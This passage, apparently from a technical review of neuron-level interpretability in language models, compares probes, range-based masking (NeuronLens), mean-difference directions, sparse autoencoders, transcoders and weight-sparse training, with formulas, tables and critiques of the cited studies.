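To measure the effect inside the model, they trained a probe on the residual stream at layer 16 and changed units in that layer only. The targeted success rate is the share of statements that the probe assigned to the intended trait after the change. Spillover is the share it assigned to neither the original trait nor the intended one.

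Raising the new trait's units while lowering the original trait's units gave targeted success above 0.8 for some traits, with little spillover. Raising the new trait's units also worked on its own. Lowering the original trait's units alone mostly caused spillover, with targeted success only about a quarter as large as the spillover. If the probe's outputs were random among the other four traits, that ratio would be a third, so lowering a trait's units removes evidence for that trait without pointing to a replacement.

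The effect on the trait names the model generated was weaker. Here the researchers changed the top 30% of units across the whole model, about 137,600, at the first generated token. The best results, for extraversion, reached roughly 50%. For agreeableness and negative emotionality, spillover was about as large as targeted success, and the model often answered "extraversion" instead. The effects for conscientiousness and open-mindedness were small. When the researchers changed only units in layer 16, targeted success was close to zero.

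Changing units in the same layer therefore gave strong control over the probe's output but almost none over the model's answer. One reason is that the probe reads the residual stream just after the changed units have added their outputs to it, whereas the answer depends on another 16 layers. Those layers can use unchanged information from the statement's earlier tokens and from earlier layers. Probes could identify the traits well from about a fifth of the way through each model, so plenty of that information would have remained.

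The probe's output is also easy to shift, because the study used the same 60 statements to choose the units, set their values and train the probe. Pushing thousands of units towards their values for one trait therefore moves the residual stream in much the same direction that the probe learned to associate with that trait. The model's later layers may rely on other directions. Antverg and Belinkov's experiments showed a similar difference between information that a probe can extract and information that a model uses.

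The results about the units also call for caution. With about 12 statements per trait, a unit's 99th percentile is almost its highest value on any of them, so clamping sets thousands of units near their maximums at once. The study reports no test that clamps an equal number of random units. It found that the top 10% of units for different traits overlapped much less than expected by chance, but the selection method itself reduces the overlap, because a unit that is most active on statements about one trait must be less active on statements about the others.

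For technical writing, a probe's output would therefore be a poor measure of success. It is better to judge the generated text, using prompts that were not used to choose the neurons.

### Acting on part of a neuron's range

All these interventions treat a neuron the same way whatever its current activation. NeuronLens, the method in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, changes a neuron only when its activation falls in the range typical of the target concept. For example, a polysemantic neuron might have activations near 4 on technical text and near 1 on sport, so one could remove the values around 4 and leave those around 1 alone.

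For each unit, the method calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activation on examples with the concept. The range is

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

which covers 98.8% of a bell curve. If the activation falls inside this range, the method sets it to zero, and otherwise it leaves it unchanged. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the range is 2.75 to 5.25. An activation of 4.3 becomes 0, while 1 and 5.3 stay as they are.

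The units in this study are hidden-state coordinates in the second-to-last layer, not MLP neurons. The researchers chose the ones with the largest average activation on the target class, ignoring sign. A coordinate that is large on every kind of text ranks highly for every class, so this ranking doesn't measure selectivity. The researchers preferred it to two alternatives because it suppressed the target class most, but it also makes removing whole coordinates especially disruptive.

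One of the datasets, AG-News, contains short news articles in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Sci/Tech is the closest to technical text. The models had to name each article's class. The researchers masked 30% of the coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B, which did the task from a few examples in the prompt, and 50% in GPT-2, which they had trained for it.

The table shows how much accuracy and confidence fell, on a scale where 1 is a fall from 100% to zero. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The first number in each cell is for masking whole coordinates, and the second is for masking only the range. The Sci/Tech rows are labeled on the assumption that the dataset uses its usual class numbering.

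| Model and target | Accuracy on target | Accuracy on other classes | Confidence on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average over targets | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.48 | 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Llama, Sci/Tech | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.46 |
| GPT-2, average over targets | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.22 |
| GPT-2, Sci/Tech | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.51 |

In Llama, acting on part of the neurons' range clearly does less damage to the other classes, without weakening the effect on the target. But the damage is still severe. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.48, from 100% to 52%, since the study used only articles that Llama had classified correctly.

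The GPT-2 results are less favourable to masking ranges. When the target was Sci/Tech, masking whole coordinates barely affected the other classes, while masking ranges cut confidence in them by 0.51. The correct class usually still came first, but by a much smaller margin. This is possibly because masking whole coordinates always removes the same ones, whereas masking ranges removes a different mixture for each article, which may leave the model in states it has never been in.

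Masking only the range also did less damage to Llama's general abilities. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 8.0, while masking whole coordinates raised it to 12.8. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 53%, compared with 51% when whole coordinates were masked.

However, the perplexity result may be weak evidence about the concept. The researchers measured the ranges just before the model writes a class name. The coordinates may have different values in the middle of a Wikipedia article, in which case the range method would leave many of them unchanged. Ranges of equal width at other values would make a useful comparison.

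The method looks better on narrower concepts. In another experiment, the researchers chose 20% of Llama's coordinates by difference of means and tested single words and punctuation marks. Masking ranges for the question mark lowered accuracy by 0.89 on question marks and by 0.09 on full stops and exclamation marks, while masking whole coordinates lowered it by 0.94 and 0.23. Masking ranges for "they" lowered accuracy by 0.61 on "they" and by 0.09 on other pronouns, while masking whole coordinates lowered it by 0.50 and 0.40.

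### Gentler changes inside the range

Setting activations to zero is a harsh choice, so the researchers also tried reducing them. In what they call adaptive dampening, an activation x inside the range becomes

new activation = 0.5 × |x − μ| / (2.5σ) × x

An activation equal to the mean becomes zero, and one at the edge of the range is halved. For example, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 4 becomes 0, 4.5 becomes 0.9, and 5.25 becomes 2.6.

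On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, adaptive dampening raised Llama's perplexity by only 0.4 to 0.6. Accuracy on the other classes usually fell by less than 0.3, whereas zeroing the range lowered it by 0.49 to 0.85. But adaptive dampening also had less effect on some target classes. Accuracy on one fell by 0.24, compared with 1.00 under zeroing. Part of the apparent improvement in specificity may therefore come from a weaker effect overall.

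### How much of another concept the range catches

A range can separate two concepts only if the unit's activations for them lie far enough apart. Suppose the activations for both concepts follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and their means are d standard deviations apart. The share of the other concept's activations that fall inside the target's range is

share caught = Φ(2.5 − d) − Φ(−2.5 − d)

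where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table also gives the AUROC for telling the two concepts apart.

| Distance between means | AUROC | Target caught | Other concept caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 99% | 99% |
| 1.5σ | 0.86 | 99% | 84% |
| 2.5σ | 0.96 | 99% | 50% |
| 4σ | 0.998 | 99% | 7% |

A unit with an AUROC of 0.86 would look quite selective, but masking only part of its range would be almost the same as masking the whole unit. Masking by range helps much only for units that separate the concepts nearly perfectly.

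*Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that the overlap between concepts varies by model, though it describes the overlap as limited. For AG-News in BERT, 52% of comparisons between two classes showed an overlap below 25%. In Llama, 18% did, and 28% showed an overlap above 75%. Llama's greater overlap is consistent with the heavy damage to its other classes, which occurred even when the intervention acted on only part of each neuron's range.

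A narrower range would help somewhat. At a distance of 1.5σ, a range of one standard deviation on either side of the mean covers 68% of the target and 30% of the other concept. Masking everything on the target's side of the midpoint between the means does better, covering 77% of the target and 23% of the other concept. The study's test of different widths in GPT-2 also suggests that narrow ranges can be efficient. Widening the range from 0.3 to 1.2 standard deviations lowered accuracy on the target class from 90% to 73%, but on the others only from 94.5% to 93.4%.

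The study also used example texts to argue that a unit's meaning changes along its range. For one Llama coordinate associated with Sci/Tech, articles near the mean were about microprocessors, while those near the lower end supposedly shifted towards World and Sports. But one of the lower-end articles was about an IBM supercomputer breaking a speed record. A language model identified the themes after being given the class names and each text's position in the range, which could have biased it towards finding a shift.

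The method can't be applied to MLP neurons without changes. Nearly all the hidden-state coordinates followed a bell curve within each class, but many MLP neurons don't. The neuron in the earlier example, which is at 0 on nine tokens out of ten and at 10 on the tenth, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so its range runs from −6.5 to 8.5. Masking this range would have no effect, because the neuron is already at 0 on the nine tokens, and the activation of 10 that marks the technical term falls outside the range.

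## Neurons compared with learned features and whole directions

All the interventions so far, including those on part of a neuron's range, change selected neurons. The same contrast sets also give a single direction that involves every neuron in a layer.

### The direction behind a neuron ranking

To find this direction, a researcher calculates the difference of means for each neuron and keeps all the results as one vector. For neurons A, B and C from the scoring example, the vector is

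d = (1.05, 3.00, −3.05)

Ranking neurons by difference of means keeps only the largest of these numbers by absolute size, while the direction keeps them all. To score a new passage, the researcher multiplies each neuron's activation by its entry in d and adds up the products. Many neurons whose activations differ slightly between technical and plain text can together contribute as much to the score as one whose activation differs greatly.

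The share of the vector's squared length in the top k neurons measures how much of the direction a ranking keeps:

share kept = (sum of the k largest squared differences) / (sum of all squared differences)

Neuron C alone accounts for 9.3/19.4, or 48%, of the squared length, and B and C together account for 94%. The square root of the share is the cosine similarity between the shortened vector and the full one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For B and C it is 0.97. If all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B had differences of equal size, any 143 of them would account for only 1% of the squared length, and the cosine similarity would be 0.1.

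The researcher should multiply each difference by the length of the neuron's output vector before calculating the share, because the scale of an activation is arbitrary. Some concentration arises by chance. If the labels were meaningless and the differences followed a bell curve, the top 1% of neurons would hold about 8% of the squared length. Shuffling the labels shows how much concentration to expect by chance in real data. Choosing the neurons on one half of the passages and measuring their share on the other half removes most of this chance effect.

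Even a large share can exaggerate what the top neurons contribute to the layer's output, because their output vectors may point in similar or different directions. The average change in the output is

Δ = sum over all neurons of (difference in activation × output vector)

Suppose one neuron has a difference of 3, 900 others have a difference of 0.1 each, and all the output vectors have length 1. The first neuron accounts for half the squared length of d and, if the output vectors are all perpendicular to each other, half the squared length of Δ. But if they all point the same way, the first neuron contributes only 3 to the length of Δ, while the other 900 together contribute 90. It therefore helps to calculate both the top neurons' share of d and how much of Δ they produce.

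### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A mean-difference direction needs labelled examples and covers one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many directions at once from unlabelled text. It takes a vector x from the model, turns it into a much longer list of unit activations z, and reconstructs the original vector from that list:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Here σ sets small or negative values to zero, and each row of W₂ is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

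loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active units)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few units. These units are the dictionary features mentioned earlier.

An SAE can separate features that neurons mix, as in the example of two neurons that store three features. The features had the directions (1, 0) for technical, (−0.5, 0.87) for French and (−0.5, −0.87) for sport. An SAE with one unit for each direction can represent a French passage with its French unit alone, although both neurons have non-zero values. But if a passage is both technical and French, a simple dot-product readout gives the two units 0.5 each, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), and the missing half is reconstruction error.

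A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can therefore substitute for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE re-expresses a vector that the model has already computed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) applied the entropy score LAPE to dictionary features instead of neurons. The features came from SAEs on the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B, and the text covered 15 languages. A feature counted as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, and if it was active less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified.

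Suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting that language, with relatively little effect on the others. Counting active features also identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard classifier. However, a language's features can be narrower than the language. One English feature's automatic description covers numbers, dates, punctuation and proper nouns in formal or factual writing, and another's covers conversation and narrative. A search for features of technical text might also find the first one.

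Dictionary features have drawbacks that neurons don't. They don't reconstruct the model's state exactly, and no feature explains the part they miss. A dictionary can also split one concept among several features, such as separate ones for code, clinical writing and engineering.

The features also depend on the training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs for *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* on one layer's MLP outputs in Gemma 3 4B, using the same settings but different random starting weights. Only 4.8% of the 262,144 features in one had a close match in the other. Neurons don't have this problem, because everyone who studies the same model is working with the same neurons.

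### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared mean-difference directions with SAE features on 500 concepts at each of four places in the residual streams of two Gemma 2 models. One concept is "technical specifications and attributes related to programming or data structures". The texts that score highest on a learned direction with this label are almost all requests for Python code, so the direction represents only one kind of technical text.

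Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones without any instruction about the concept. The test set also had harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each direction to the model's residual stream while it followed ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

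| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |

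The mean difference detected concepts better than SAE features did. It also steered better than they did, but much worse than a prompt. Word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.914, so much of the detection performance comes from vocabulary. The positives and most negatives also came from different models, so a method could partly succeed by recognising which model wrote the text. The harder negatives reduce this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote both them and the positives.

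The linear probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but was much worse at steering. Neurons D and E illustrate a possible reason. The probe's weights for them were 1 and −1, and the weight on D served only to cancel the effect of punctuation on E. Adding the probe's direction to the model's state would also raise D, which has nothing to do with technical text. The mean difference for the same two neurons is (0, −2), so adding it would change only E.

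AxBench did not test single neurons, so its results don't show how much steering or detection would suffer from keeping only the largest entries of an MLP-level direction. Its low scores for SAEs partly reflect poor labels. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss broader ideas. When they used the training examples to choose the feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

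Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including computer science, physics and cooking. They measured the share of a post's tokens on which each feature was active and matched features to tags with a calibrated F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

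TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed positives. π is the actual share of positive posts, and π₀ is the share the researcher assumes, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. Suppose a feature detects 90 of 100 technical passages and wrongly flags 5 of 100 others. Its ordinary F1 is 0.92. If the researcher assumes that only one passage in 1,000 is technical, each false positive counts 999 times and the score falls to 0.03. The same correction would work for neurons, whose scores on contrast sets of equal size are a poor guide to their performance on ordinary text.

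With the new labels, features for several forums steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but less well than prompts. The comparison somewhat favors the features, because the method kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, while the LoRA score covers AxBench's broader list of concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts were easier. But features nearly matched prompts on the rating that measured only the concept's presence. The earlier weak results were therefore at least partly due to how features were chosen and labelled.

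Steering with a feature also has more in common with steering along a mean difference than it may seem. Jørgensen and Hansen set one feature's activation to a chosen value, reconstruct the vector and add the original reconstruction error back. Everything except the changed feature cancels out, so the result is

new vector = x + (new activation − old activation) × the feature's direction

### Transcoder features that match single neurons

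If neurons mixed concepts at random, a transcoder would have to learn directions unlike those of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the learned directions differ from the neurons' directions in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to express a gated neuron's input as a single direction. When gate·x is large, the neuron's activation is close to (gate·x) × (up·x). If up·x is also large and positive, the activation rises fastest along the sum of the gate and up vectors. If up·x is strongly negative, the activation depends mainly on the difference between the two vectors. They therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations.

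A transcoder feature counted as a neuron feature if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. This test is demanding because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

At a layer two thirds of the way through the model, neuron features accounted for only 6% to 37% of the units in the Gemma 3 transcoders but 58% to 83% of all activations. In two Llama 3.1 8B transcoders, they accounted for 59% and 65% of activations. The finding is weaker over a wider range of layers. With the 0.7 cut-off, the share averaged over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in only 7 of the 13 transcoders. It was usually lower still in the first half.

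A neuron's activation also predicted whether its matching feature was active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the features were active only about a third as often as their neurons, even though a neuron counted as active only when it was among the 32 strongest on a token. Such a feature resembles the neuron with a stricter cut-off, which may be why it looks cleaner.

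Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how much these neuron features matter by comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so similar Jacobians mean the transcoder and the MLP respond similarly to small changes. In one late layer, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and for its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for the remaining features. In a study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the contributions of the relevant neuron features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The addition test is better evidence that the model uses these features, because the Jacobian covers only small changes.

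### Which features return in a second training run

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as stable if its input and output directions both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of one feature in the other run. One pair had 262,144 features each and kept the 64 largest activations on each token, a design known as TopK. These are the approximate results:

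| Type of feature | Number | Share that was stable |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron features | 14,200 | 89% |
| Other features | 248,000 | 3% |

Quadrupling the number of features added few stable ones. A transcoder with about a million features had 22,000 stable features, close to the 20,480 units that result from counting each of the layer's 10,240 neurons twice, once for each sign.

The study concludes that most reliably learned features are neuron features, but this depends on the type of transcoder. With the same number of features, JumpReLU transcoders, which give each unit its own activation threshold, had about 67,000 stable features and only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 of the stable features therefore didn't match a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they haven't explained them.

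Training may cause some of the instability. In the TopK transcoders, many of the other features had moved little from their random starting directions. When the researchers initialized the input directions to those of neurons, the share that ended with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The training objective therefore allows very different dictionaries, and a feature in one of them need not be part of the model's computation.

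A dictionary of learned features can still improve on single neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, and none was specific to the colour. Transcoder features that each combined two to four neurons gave a much cleaner signal for "red".

### Broad concepts and word pairs

On the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier, which covered properties such as language, code, sentiment and toxicity, the best single neuron separated the examples at least as well as the best single transcoder feature in every model tested. The average advantage in AUC ranged from 0.011 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.071 for Gemma 2 2B. Neurons still led, but by less, when the probes could use 16 units. These results give little reason to expect a transcoder feature to detect a broad property like technical writing better than a neuron does.

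Transcoders did better on tasks about specific word pairs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test with 1,500 pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they collected 1,600 passages that ended with it, plus 800 with the second word but not the first and 800 with the first but not the second. They then looked for units in the first six layers that could distinguish the pair from these alternatives.

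Neurons reached a reported mean AUC of 0.988, but the detailed results show that this took about eight neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neurons averaged 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for single transcoder features.

Next, they searched a large sample of web text for the example that most activated the best single unit for each pair. The table shows how often this example contained the pair.

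| Model | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |

A neuron can separate "social security" fairly well from phrases with only one of the two words, yet respond most strongly to something else, as in Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Pythia. A search for neurons that detect a technical term such as "prime factors" would have the same problem.

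The zero shows only that the word pair isn't what activates the chosen neuron most. Neurons may still carry information about word pairs, since several could each respond moderately to "social security" and together identify it, as three neurons did in Pythia. The high AUC for groups of eight fits this explanation.

A layer may also have too few neurons for each pair to have its own. In the web sample, 11,614 pairs were common enough for the test, while one layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, which also have to represent everything else. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has many more neurons per layer, divided into small groups, and only a few groups are active on each token. The rate for the neurons in these groups was 20.1%, almost as high as for the Qwen transcoder.

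The 75.6% match rate isn't typical of transcoders either. The features for Qwen came from a variant that trains dictionaries of several sizes together. An ordinary TopK transcoder for the same model had a similar AUC but a match rate of only 2.6%. Match rates can therefore differ widely despite similar AUCs, both between dictionaries and between neurons and features.

### Reconstruction, predictions and sorting tests

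To compare neurons and transcoders as substitutes for the full MLP layers, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen most active neurons on each token and set the others to zero. They then measured the error in the substitute's output relative to the real layer's, using the fraction of variance unexplained, and the difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

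Without correction, neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures. The researchers then trained a linear map to adjust the output of the remaining neurons. With this map, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the neurons still reconstructed each layer's output less accurately. An error in a direction that later layers don't use has no effect on the predictions, so part of what a transcoder learns may improve only the reconstruction.

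However, the linear map gave the neurons an advantage because it was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, while the transcoders received no such training. The result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer carry enough information for good predictions, but a fair comparison would give the transcoders the same extra training.

A sorting test measured how easily one unit's example texts can be told apart from another's. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given ten excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit one more excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations.

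The test measures whether a judge can tell two units apart, not whether each has a single meaning. If one neuron responds to recipes and error messages and another to football and tax law, a judge could sort most excerpts correctly even though both neurons are polysemantic. Neurons' good results at the top of their range are therefore weak evidence that each has one meaning there. The drop across the wider range is more informative because it is consistent with neurons often activating moderately on unrelated text, which a search for technical neurons has to allow for.

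### Training models with cleaner neurons

One can also train a model in a way that discourages mixing, rather than decomposing its neurons after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

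They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they set as many units as possible to their average activations while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

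The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons in the first MLP. One is positive on both single and double opening quotes. The other is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones, so its sign distinguishes the two types. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the units they examined had a single meaning throughout the training data. Sparse weights therefore make neurons with a single meaning more common but don't guarantee them.

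The method also makes models less capable for their size and much less efficient to train. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable ones. They also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two, but describe the results as preliminary.

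A 2026 replication again found mostly smaller circuits in weight-sparse models, but it cast doubt on whether the circuits show how the models work. Pruning could produce a circuit even for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a man's name and "when" a woman's. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Pruning also changed the role of some units. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the intact one, so a researcher who looked only at the pruned model would have called it a question neuron.

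These results concern the pruning rather than the sparse training, and the replication set units to zero instead of their averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists also passed a test on the unpruned model. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. The unpruned model did make more mistakes on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.
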